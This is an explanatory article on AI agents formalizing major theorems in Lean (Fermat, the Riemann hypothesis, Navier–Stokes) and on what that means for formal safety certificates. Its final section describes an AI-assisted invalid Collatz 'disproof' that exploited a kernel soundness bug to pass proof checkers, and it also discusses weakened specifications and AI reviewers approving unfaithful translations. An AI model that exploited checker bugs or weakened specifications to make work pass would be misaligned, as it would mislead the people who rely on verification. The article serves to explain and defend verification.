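Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat noted it in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, a team of AI agents at Anthropic wrote a complete proof in Lean in eleven days, which mathematicians had expected to take years. The theorem was the last one left to formalize on *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, Freek Wiedijk's twenty-year-old list of challenges for proof assistants.

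The agents were dozens of copies of Anthropic's language model Claude, working in parallel. People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Otherwise they offered encouragement and occasional remarks about priorities, such as saying that a certain part should be done soon. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the finished proof has 29,511 theorems, with about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside their proofs. It is about 13 million lines long, including about 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate, and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

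Even a one-line theorem statement can contain a mistake. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false unless it requires a, b and c to be positive, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives this example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. The statement that the agents proved does include the requirement. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) prints the statement in full. Anyone who knows the notation can check it in a minute, and none of the 13 million lines beneath it can change its meaning.

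### The argument in outline

The agents followed a 1995 simplification of Wiles's argument. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution for some large prime p. Then the equation y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) would describe a curve known as the Frey curve. Wiles's argument shows that this curve is modular. Roughly, this means that the numbers of solutions to the curve's equation in clock arithmetic, counted for each prime size of clock, match the coefficients of a single, highly symmetric function called a modular form. Every modular form has a level, a whole number that loosely measures its complexity. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet implies that a solution to Fermat's equation would give a matching form at level 2. No form of the required kind exists at that level, so there is no solution. Ribet's step also requires that a certain structure attached to the Frey curve doesn't break into smaller pieces,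 which follows from work by Barry Mazur.

Only n = 4 and the odd primes need a proof, because a solution a, b, c for n = 15, for example, would give the solution a⁵, b⁵, c⁵ for n = 3. The agents' version of Mazur's step works only for primes from 17 upwards. An earlier formalization by people, called flt-regular, covers the smaller odd primes, as Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026). It applies to all "regular" primes, and the first prime that isn't regular is 37.

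The agents also reused other human work. They built everything on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from flt-regular and from Buzzard's own project to formalize the theorem. Buzzard's project also supplied the plan for the opening steps. So the eleven days were the last stage of a much longer effort. They also exclude Anthropic's failed attempts, which contributed about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof.

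### How Prove2Me divided the work

In those failed attempts, the agents had some early success, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab, the Columbia University lab behind Prove2Me, the platform Anthropic switched to. Tianyi Peng, who works at Anthropic and runs a research group at Columbia, had designed Prove2Me with colleagues there.

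Files in an ordinary Lean project depend on one another. When one changes, Lean has to recompile every file that builds on it, and agents that edit the same files get in each other's way. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which statements and proofs are separate objects. An agent posts a theorem statement with a description in ordinary language and `sorry` in place of a proof. Nobody can edit the statement after that. Any agent may then submit a proof, which may rely on other posted statements, including unproved ones.

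The running example is a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. If one picks more than half of the corners of an n-dimensional cube, then some picked corner has at least √n picked neighbours. (In a square, any three corners include one that is next to both of the others, and 2 is more than √2.) Huang's proof combines three lemmas about matrices. On Prove2Me, an agent wrote a complete proof of the theorem that imports these lemmas and a small auxiliary one as if they were already proved. Each lemma then became a separate task, which another agent could finish without downloading the main proof. Once the last lemma is proved, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

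Agents can also submit disproofs. While working on Huang's theorem, one agent built on a statement that lacked a boundary condition, and a second agent proved the statement false. The first agent posted a corrected version, which completed that branch of the proof.

The result is a graph with the goal at the top and open statements at its edges. An agent can pick any open statement to work on, and it can search the descriptions for a result that already exists. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day of the Fermat run and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They often overestimated how long a step would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, one agent finished a step listed as taking weeks in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because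 it had already proved the hard part as part of an earlier proof.

In Prove2Me, a person normally approves a project's goal, the definitions it depends on and the main lemmas. To help people who can't read Lean, an agent that hasn't seen the source text translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics for comparison. The Fermat run left much more of this work to agents, which wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's.

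### False statements caught during the run

Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. The kernel rejects any attempted proof of a false statement, but agents can waste days trying to prove one or building on it. On the ninth day, an agent found a false statement at 10:10 a.m. By 12:54 p.m., the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it.

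The reviewers also made mistakes. On the last morning, one approved a false lemma. Before anyone had written a proof that used it, another reviewer found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about.

That evening, about an hour and a half before the run ended, a reviewer rechecked its reasoning in response to another agent's objection and found an error in its earlier approval. It had assumed that two maps must be equal if they agree after multiplication by a number r. This fails wherever multiplication by r can give the same result for different values. On a twelve-hour clock, for instance, twice 3 and twice 9 are both 6. The reviewer concluded that the lemma was false as stated and decided to post a correction.

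These cases show that copies of one model can catch each other's errors, at least when one copy calculates what another had only argued. They can't establish how often reviewers missed a false statement, because Anthropic published only selected excerpts, most of them chosen by Claude. Such misses don't affect the final theorem, because a false statement would have stayed unproved on the platform, and no completed proof could have relied on it.

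### What checking took

Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved at 10:01 p.m. on August 17. The check was still incomplete, because the platform compiles each proof separately and takes the statements that proof relies on as given. If the proof of A used B and the proof of B used A, both would pass although neither theorem had been proved. When someone on the team asked whether the whole theorem was now formalized, an agent advised describing it as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

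The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. A day later it built everything as a single Lean project, which rules out circular proofs because Lean doesn't let files import each other in a loop. The build also derives Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version. Comparator, the tool for checking untrusted proofs, then accepted the result. Finally, Anthropic ran nanoda, a separate implementation of Lean's kernel in Rust. This was a sensible precaution because that kernel has had bugs.

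Anthropic also asked Buzzard to look at the code. Buzzard tried to compile it in a sandbox, quickly ran out of memory, and told Anthropic that no verdict was possible without seeing it compile. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled there, though it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib, and comparator accepted it. Anthropic reports that a full build on a machine of that size takes 5 hours and 52 minutes. An outsider can therefore check the theorem without trusting Anthropic or understanding the proof, but needs a more powerful machine than a laptop.

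### Why Mathlib would not accept the code

Two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude what might keep the proof out of Mathlib, and Claude listed many obstacles. More than 900 of the proof's files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, which only two of Mathlib's own files exceed. The published code has no comments. About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The repetition arose because each agent proved its theorem in isolation and often restated what it needed.

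Many of the results are also too narrow for a general library. The agents proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and Wiles only in the cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. Mathlib also has a backlog of more than 2,600 proposed contributions. Its rules require contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them, which is not feasible for 13 million lines.

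Buzzard's project has different aims. It has £1 million of public funding, and the grant runs until September 2029, according to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*. For the proof itself, Buzzard promised the funder only a reduction of the theorem to results known in the 1980s, and the agents' proof goes far beyond that. But he also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document that lets people explore a modern proof, and that work remains to be done.

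Code like this is also hard to maintain. Moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair. This is at most a nuisance for a theorem about whole numbers, which will never need proving again. But a safety certificate covers a system that its developers keep changing, and as with seL4, even small changes can require a lot of re-verification. Agents could probably make such repairs far faster than people, but someone would still have to check after each change that the definitions in the certificate have kept their meaning.

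### From six years to 24 days

Large formalizations used to take people years. Georges Gonthier and colleagues took more than six years to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem, according to Knies's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*. Volunteers took about eighteen months to complete the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which checked a theorem of the Fields medallist Peter Scholze. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. announced that its agent Gauss had formalized the strong prime number theorem, a precise estimate of how many primes lie below a given number, in three weeks.

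| Formalization | Done by | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson theorem, 2012 | People | Over 6 years | – |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment, 2022 | People | About 18 months | – |
| Strong prime number theorem, 2025 | Gauss, with human guidance | 3 weeks | About 25,000 |
| Textbook on algebraic combinatorics, 2026 | 30,000 agent runs | 7 days | 130,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | Dozens of Claude agents | 11 days | 13 million |
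| Classification of finite simple groups, October 2026 | Dozens of agents, directed by people | 24 days | 43.1 million |

Line counts exaggerate the growth because the Fermat proof is so repetitive. Even so, the last row would have seemed far-fetched two years earlier. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and the classification lists them all. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, and the Feit–Thompson theorem is only its first major step. In a 2024 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, one participant thought it was hopeless for people to formalize the proof and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI.

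Axiom, the company that makes AxiomProver, finished formalizing the classification of finite simple groups in October 2026. The work went beyond transcription because the published articles contained mistakes. Most were minor, but Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) counts 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published record. The most serious mistake was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided it by using an alternative argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. AI agents under expert direction can therefore formalize a body of work that contains mistakes, as long as most of it is correct.

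Costs are harder to compare. The combinatorics textbook took about $100,000 of metered computing. Chen and colleagues report that users of Prove2Me later formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms, in 151,000 lines, with two consumer subscriptions that together cost about $400. The costs differ by a factor of 250, but the comparison is rough because the later project had newer models as well as a better platform, and subscriptions are priced differently from metered use. For the Fermat run, Anthropic reports about six billion output tokens but no price. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, the output would cost $150,000, not counting input. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers used agents on three personal subscriptions to formalize, in three days, Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

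### A statement that rests on 5,600 lines

The classification takes far more definitions to state than Fermat's Last Theorem does, and this difference matters for safety certificates. Its statement has to name every group on the list, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't define. Axiom's statement takes its definitions from Tau Ceti, a Lean library in which AI systems write and review all the code while people control the roadmaps, according to Lean's package registry. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from that library. Buzzard estimated that about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, and had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. Buzzard considered the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement to be by far the best evidence that it is right.

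That evidence is good against one kind of error. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong and described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and no proof could exist. But a successful proof is no evidence against a definition that is too loose. If one of the families on the list took in groups that don't belong there, a theorem stating only that every finite simple group is on the list would still be provable, and in fact easier to prove. The same goes for a safety specification that accidentally permits too much.

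Axiom's next release may make large definitions easier to trust. In November 2026, the company formalized the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page online reference work on algebraic geometry, in about 16 million lines. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents the result as a library for others to build on, with each Lean declaration linked to the human text it came from. Readers can compare definitions one at a time with a text that many mathematicians already use.

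### How much carries over to a model of the world

The Fermat run removes one serious doubt about guaranteed safe AI, which was whether AI agents could build a large body of new definitions and lemmas and keep the parts consistent. A certificate for any complicated system would need many definitions and lemmas that no library contains. For Fermat, the agents had to define modular curves, Hecke algebras, Néron models and many other objects that Mathlib lacked, then make results from different fields fit together. Buzzard concluded that such AI-written formalizations are now robust enough for others to build on.

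The agents also worked from a proof that specialists had studied for thirty years. When an agent needed to check whether a statement was true, it could often recall the answer. For example, one agent checking the points on a curve confirmed a few values by hand and relied on a published classification for the rest. Engineers have good models of many individual machines, but nobody has published a complete, agreed account of how a power grid or a hospital would respond to a capable AI system. Agents writing such an account would have to decide many things that the Fermat agents could look up.

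The short goal was an even bigger advantage, because it made errors in the intermediate definitions harmless. A wrong definition would either have blocked the proof or made no difference to the result. Asher used AI agents to compare parts of the Lean code with the papers behind it and found several differences. For example, the 1995 account defines "modular" through geometric properties of a curve, whereas the Lean code requires only that certain coefficients match, and the comparison found no formal proof connecting the two definitions. This difference doesn't affect Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement doesn't involve modular curves.

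A safety certificate can't keep its definitions out of the statement in this way, because its statement is about the model and the specification. Suppose a model of a chemical plant omits the possibility that a valve sticks. The omission makes safety easier to prove, and no reviewing agent could find it by calculation, as the Fermat agents found false lemmas, because the mathematics is correct. Someone has to compare the model with the plant. Testing the model against records of the plant's behavior could replace part of that comparison, much as the known terms of a sequence helped to test Gemini's formal definitions, but only for situations that have already occurred.

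## New theorems with Lean proofs: Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's 722 papers and the Riemann hypothesis

The Fermat agents formalized a theorem that specialists had accepted for decades. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved new theorems, and many of the results came with Lean code. These theorems had no trusted human proof, so mathematicians had to decide how much they could conclude from the code alone.

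### A singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For an incompressible fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f and ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force. The first equation is Newton's second law, with the acceleration on the left and the forces on the right. The second means that the fluid can't be squeezed into a smaller volume. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether motion that starts out smooth can break down in a finite time.

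The institute's official text lists four statements, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. Statement A is that smooth motion in infinite space stays smooth forever if no outside force acts on the fluid. Statement C is that some smooth starting motion and smooth force lead to a breakdown. B and D are the same two statements for a space that repeats.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof of C and D, found by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that a fluid initially at rest, with a smooth force acting on it and finite energy throughout, can reach unbounded speeds within a finite time. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and becomes longer and thinner as it speeds up.

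Statements A and C aren't opposites, because only C allows a force. The proof therefore solved the prize problem as the institute had written it, but left open whether a fluid can break down without a force. Even for one of the best-known problems in mathematics, people have to read the exact statement to know what a proof has settled. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that a fluid can break down without a force, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

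The theorem is also about the equations rather than real fluids. No real fluid moves infinitely fast, so the equations stop describing the fluid at a singularity. OpenAI notes that one would then have to track individual particles. Similarly, a safety certificate is a proof about a world model, so it doesn't guarantee safety where that model is inaccurate.

The system first used nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, to solve a related problem. They proved that solutions to the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Different groups worked on different statements, and the group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. That group had the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took 17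 hours to write and check the Lean version.

Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compares those 17 hours with an old rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a working week. If a page of research takes twenty times as long, the 166-page paper would have needed 132,800 person-hours, or about 66 years of full-time work. The comparison is rough, because the factor of twenty is a guess and the 17 hours are elapsed time for a system that can run many agents in parallel, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean proof gave mathematicians confidence that the theorem was correct.

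### How many of the 722 papers have a Lean proof?

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal frontier model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Almost all the results came from a simple prompt.

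*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the release, includes papers on the Unique Games Conjecture, faster matrix multiplication, and the plane-colouring problem from the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark. The plane-colouring result would rule out 5 as the minimum number of colours needed, leaving only 6 and 7. According to the repository's introduction, the papers are at different stages of verification, and some of the unformalized ones could have problems. A sign error has already led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

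The number of papers with Lean code is hard to establish. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), a French news article from two days after the release, counts 162 manuscripts as verified in Lean. Five weeks later, Kevin Buzzard wrote on Xena that about 45% of the 722 papers (which would be about 325) come with some Lean code, and that 290 theorems do.

These figures probably count different things. The selection's Lean labels apply to whole families of related papers, so a paper can have the label because of code written for another paper in its family. That could explain why there are more papers with code than formalized theorems. The figure of 162 may be lower because it is earlier or counts only finished verifications. The 290 figure is the most useful for judging the release because Buzzard also reports how many of those formalizations cover the main result.

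Of the 290, about 38 (13%) have Lean code that neither proves nor states the paper's main theorem. If each of the other 250 or so belongs to a single paper, only about a third of the 722 papers have their main theorem in Lean. The title result of Paper 194, for example, is a proof in full generality of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem in commutative algebra since 1960, but the Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers even the corollary an impressive achievement. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were still incomplete. But a reader who sees "with Lean code" beside the title could easily assume that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

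### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard's post sets out what someone has to check before trusting an AI-written Lean proof:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

The false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which a, b and c can all be 0, fails the first question. Lean still compiles it, because compiling a definition shows only that it is grammatical. Lean would never accept a proof of that version, because it is false, but it can accept a proof of a statement that is true but too weak. Suppose someone required a, b and c to be positive and, by mistake, also required c to be no larger than a. Then aⁿ + bⁿ would always be greater than cⁿ, because aⁿ alone would be at least cⁿ. Lean would accept a short proof of this, and only a reader could notice that the statement was not Fermat's Last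 Theorem.

The second question is simple, but answering it can require a very large computer, as Buzzard found with the Fermat code. The third is needed because a big AI-written library can redefine a familiar name or symbol, so that the final line looks right but means something else. Comparator catches this if the trusted file with the statement imports only Mathlib. The fourth covers kernel errors and code that tampers with the checking. Running several independent checkers on an exported copy of the proof guards against both.

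None of this requires following the proof, but the first question still needs a person who understands the subject. As of mid-November, people had not gone through all four questions for many of OpenAI's papers, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures. Soon afterwards, people did check everything for the Riemann hypothesis, and they did it quickly.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for complex numbers s with real part greater than 1, and a standard method extends it to every other s except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½, which implies that the prime numbers follow their expected distribution about as closely as possible.

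On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found by working with Claude. The proof also covers the corresponding claim for a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean with no mathematical paper, because Claude's attempts at a readable text had come to more than 250,000 pages. Quanta Magazine contrasts the work with OpenAI's October release. Alpöge contributed expertise over many exchanges with Claude, which pulled ahead near the end.

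The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, as a two-line definition. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Mathlib writes the excluded even numbers as −2(n + 1), because Lean counts from 0 and n = 0 has to give −2. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one. The condition s ≠ 1 ensures that this arbitrary choice can't affect the hypothesis. A number theorist can learn to read these lines in a few minutes, although they rely on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which experts had checked long before.

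A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Two organizations endorsed it: the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library. The statement goes through Buzzard's four questions:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | It is Mathlib's own, vetted by experts in Lean and number theory |
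| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared it with a file that imports only Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it, including two with correctness proofs of their own |

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes one set of checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib used in the build was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, because anyone who could change Mathlib's definition of the zeta function could prove a different theorem under the same name. The exported proof takes up 62 gigabytes, and nanoda, the independent kernel that Anthropic had used on the Fermat proof,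 checked it in 28 minutes on 80 threads.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so Claude helped to check a proof that it had helped to write. The result doesn't depend on Claude's opinion, though, because the checkers are ordinary programs. Sutherland published the files and commands, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the run without any AI. An AI system's judgement that a statement is faithful can't be checked this way.

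### A proof that people accepted before they understood it

On the day of the release, when nobody had finished checking the code, Quanta Magazine predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone fully understood it. Attempts to explain it began at once. Rubinstein (2026) published a 164-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, on November 21 and expanded it to 265 pages the next day, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright, so the inequality remains unproved in the guide.

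If a mathematician had submitted that document without the Lean proof, it would have counted as a conditional result with thirteen gaps. The Lean proof removed doubt about the theorem, so the guide could concentrate on why it is true. Knowing that an argument works also makes it easier to explain.

The proof became much shorter within days. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein ran the short version through comparator, and all six kernels accepted it. Nobody had to examine the theorem statements again because they were identical to the original ones. This property would also be useful in safety work, because an AI system could replace a certificate's proof any number of times, and people would need to review the certificate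 again only if the statement, the definitions or the model had changed.

Some mathematicians find this way of settling questions unsatisfying. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman accepts theorems verified in Lean but considers doing so basically an appeal to authority. He describes proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic, and argues that mathematicians acquire knowledge by questioning their own intuitions as the sceptic would. Lean automates the sceptic's checks, but mathematicians still have to do that learning themselves.

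For mathematics this seems right, since most mathematicians want to understand why a theorem holds. The loss is smaller for a safety certificate, because a correct proof about a train's brakes benefits passengers even if nobody enjoys reading it. Still, the seL4 developers found hundreds of faults in their specifications while struggling with the proofs, and people who never work through a proof lose that chance to discover that their specification is wrong.

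### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

Alpöge had published no written proof to compare with the Lean code. OpenAI had published one for Navier–Stokes, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, object that the Lean code doesn't verify that written proof. If someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, a Lean check shows that the theorem is true. It doesn't show that the formal proof follows the written one.

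A small example shows how the third can fail. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this, based on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. That product is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. GPT-6 Astra instead used the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and produced a valid Lean proof, which therefore does not confirm the original argument.

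The paper finds two such mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One concerns a function F on a two-dimensional torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. The written proof controls m derivatives of a related function by using m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean proof uses m + 5, because the two proofs make an infinite sum converge in different ways. The Lean estimate is weaker, but F has derivatives of every order, and the Lean proof still reaches the final theorem. The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The written proof cites a theorem from the literature, while the Lean proof needs only an easier fact and arrives at a different bound.

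Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They object that people may trust the paper's lemmas because of the Lean proof and then build on them. That is a fair warning to mathematicians, but it applies little to a safety certificate, whose users rely on the final theorem and may never see a written proof.

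Authors can also close most of this gap. The results and text of *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) came largely from AI agents. Each of the paper's own numbered definitions, statements and proof steps has a Lean counterpart, except for some comparisons that rest on cited results. The paper's repository lists differences in form between the Lean version and the text, such as explicit constants in place of O-notation. The human author checked the main Lean definitions and statements.

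### What the undecidability theorem implies

Bastounis and colleagues also make the much broader claim that faithful AI translation of mathematics is harder than any computational problem. Their argument starts with an imaginary textbook whose author has a computer program that lists infinitely many polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

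The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if n does. With at least nine unknowns, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial on the list whether n exists, even if it can use an oracle for the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops). More complicated definitions of the same kind lead to even harder problems, without limit.

Lean doesn't necessarily detect the missing n. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. If a translator uses this function, n becomes 0 and r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the identity even though the textbook's r doesn't exist.

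The theorem shows that no translator can, for every possible text, either translate it faithfully or correctly report that no faithful translation exists. It implies nothing about any single statement. In the example just given, one line of arithmetic shows that n doesn't exist. The halting problem is undecidable in the same sense, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop. Both results are also consistent with a tool that sometimes gives up.

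A translator can also avoid the decision by writing "such an n exists" into the Lean statement as part of the claim, so that nobody can prove the theorem without proving that too. Deciding whether the claim is true may still be impossible in general, but that was always so in mathematics. The undecidability result doesn't matter in practice for the Riemann hypothesis, because people have read the statement and agree on what it means.

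A failure described in the same paper is better evidence that AI translation needs human readers. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that AI systems had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, in about 45,000 declarations and 500,000 lines. Meta reported in its paper that 56% of the target statements in one of the books had Lean versions. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who examined these versions, couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the system appeared to have proved exactly the results already in Mathlib. To check whether its translations were faithful, the project relied mainly on other AI systems.

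A safety specification that AI systems write and other AI systems approve could fail in the same way. 

### Statements that people agreed on in advance

The definitions behind a theorem can be trivial to check or close to impossible:

| Theorem or conjecture | What a reader has to check beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One line |
| Riemann hypothesis | Nothing, since the statement is in Mathlib |
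| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Over 10,000 lines |

The Hodge conjecture is another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. Nobody disputes what the conjecture is, but a version proposed for the Formal Conjectures library in the autumn of 2026 takes more than 10,000 lines to write down. Mathlib lacks several of the objects the conjecture mentions, so the code has to build them.

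There is no agreed informal statement of "this system is safe" to compare a formal one with. Mathematicians fixed the wording of the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem years before anyone had a proof, and they had no reason to make the problems easy. A company that needs a safety certificate would probably write the specification itself, while learning what its tools could prove. If a proof attempt failed, the company could improve the system or weaken the specification, and weakening the specification would often be easier.

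Safety certificates could have some of the protection that famous problems have. An outside body could publish a specification before developers start their proofs, as the Clay Institute did with its four statements, and comparator could confirm that the proof matches it. Reviewers could also check whether the specification would have forbidden past accidents. These measures would work best for narrow properties that engineers already agree on, such as the requirement that a program never reads outside its own memory. They would help much less with harm to people, because experts disagree about what the specification should forbid, and even a perfect specification would need a model of how the system causes the harm.

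## Errors in Lean's proof checker and its AI-written verified replacement

Even when everyone agrees on a statement, the checker has to reject invalid proofs of it. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar had published. It was written with the help of AI and contained no `sorry`. The conjecture, which is almost a century old, concerns a procedure: halve a number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. The disproof also passed a copy of nanoda, the independent kernel that people use as a second check.

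### Two missing checks

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the failure in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The two programs each lacked a check, in different places.

The kernel's gap was in how it handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is a kind of data defined by the ways of building it. A tree, for instance, can be defined as a label together with a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because the smaller trees appear inside another type, the list. The kernel converts such definitions into a simpler form, and in some cases the conversion dropped part of the definition before the kernel had checked it. Nanoda did check that part, but Kumar's copy was a week old and lacked a check on a name in another kind of expression. In the disproof, the part that the kernel didn't check contained something that the old nanoda accepted.

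Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof. Any statement follows from `False`, so the same fault could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture just as easily. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

An ordinary Lean file couldn't trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that translates users' text for the kernel catches the faulty definition. Triggering it took metaprogramming, in this case code that passes a definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura rejected the idea because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a proof that exploited the bug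 could get past even comparator.

Someone else had reported the fault in nanoda, and its developers had fixed it about a week before the kernel bug became known. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

### The bug hunt

The Collatz bug was one of several. Six days before fixing it, Lean's developers repaired another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug was less serious because, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), it could be exploited only by a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and it did not affect comparator.

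Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean FRO search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. It found further programming mistakes, and the developers fixed them all. De Moura published a second postmortem, on the search for kernel bugs, on August 24. The next major release, in September, focused on the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports three soundness issues that adversarial testing with AI had exposed, and lists extra defensive checks.

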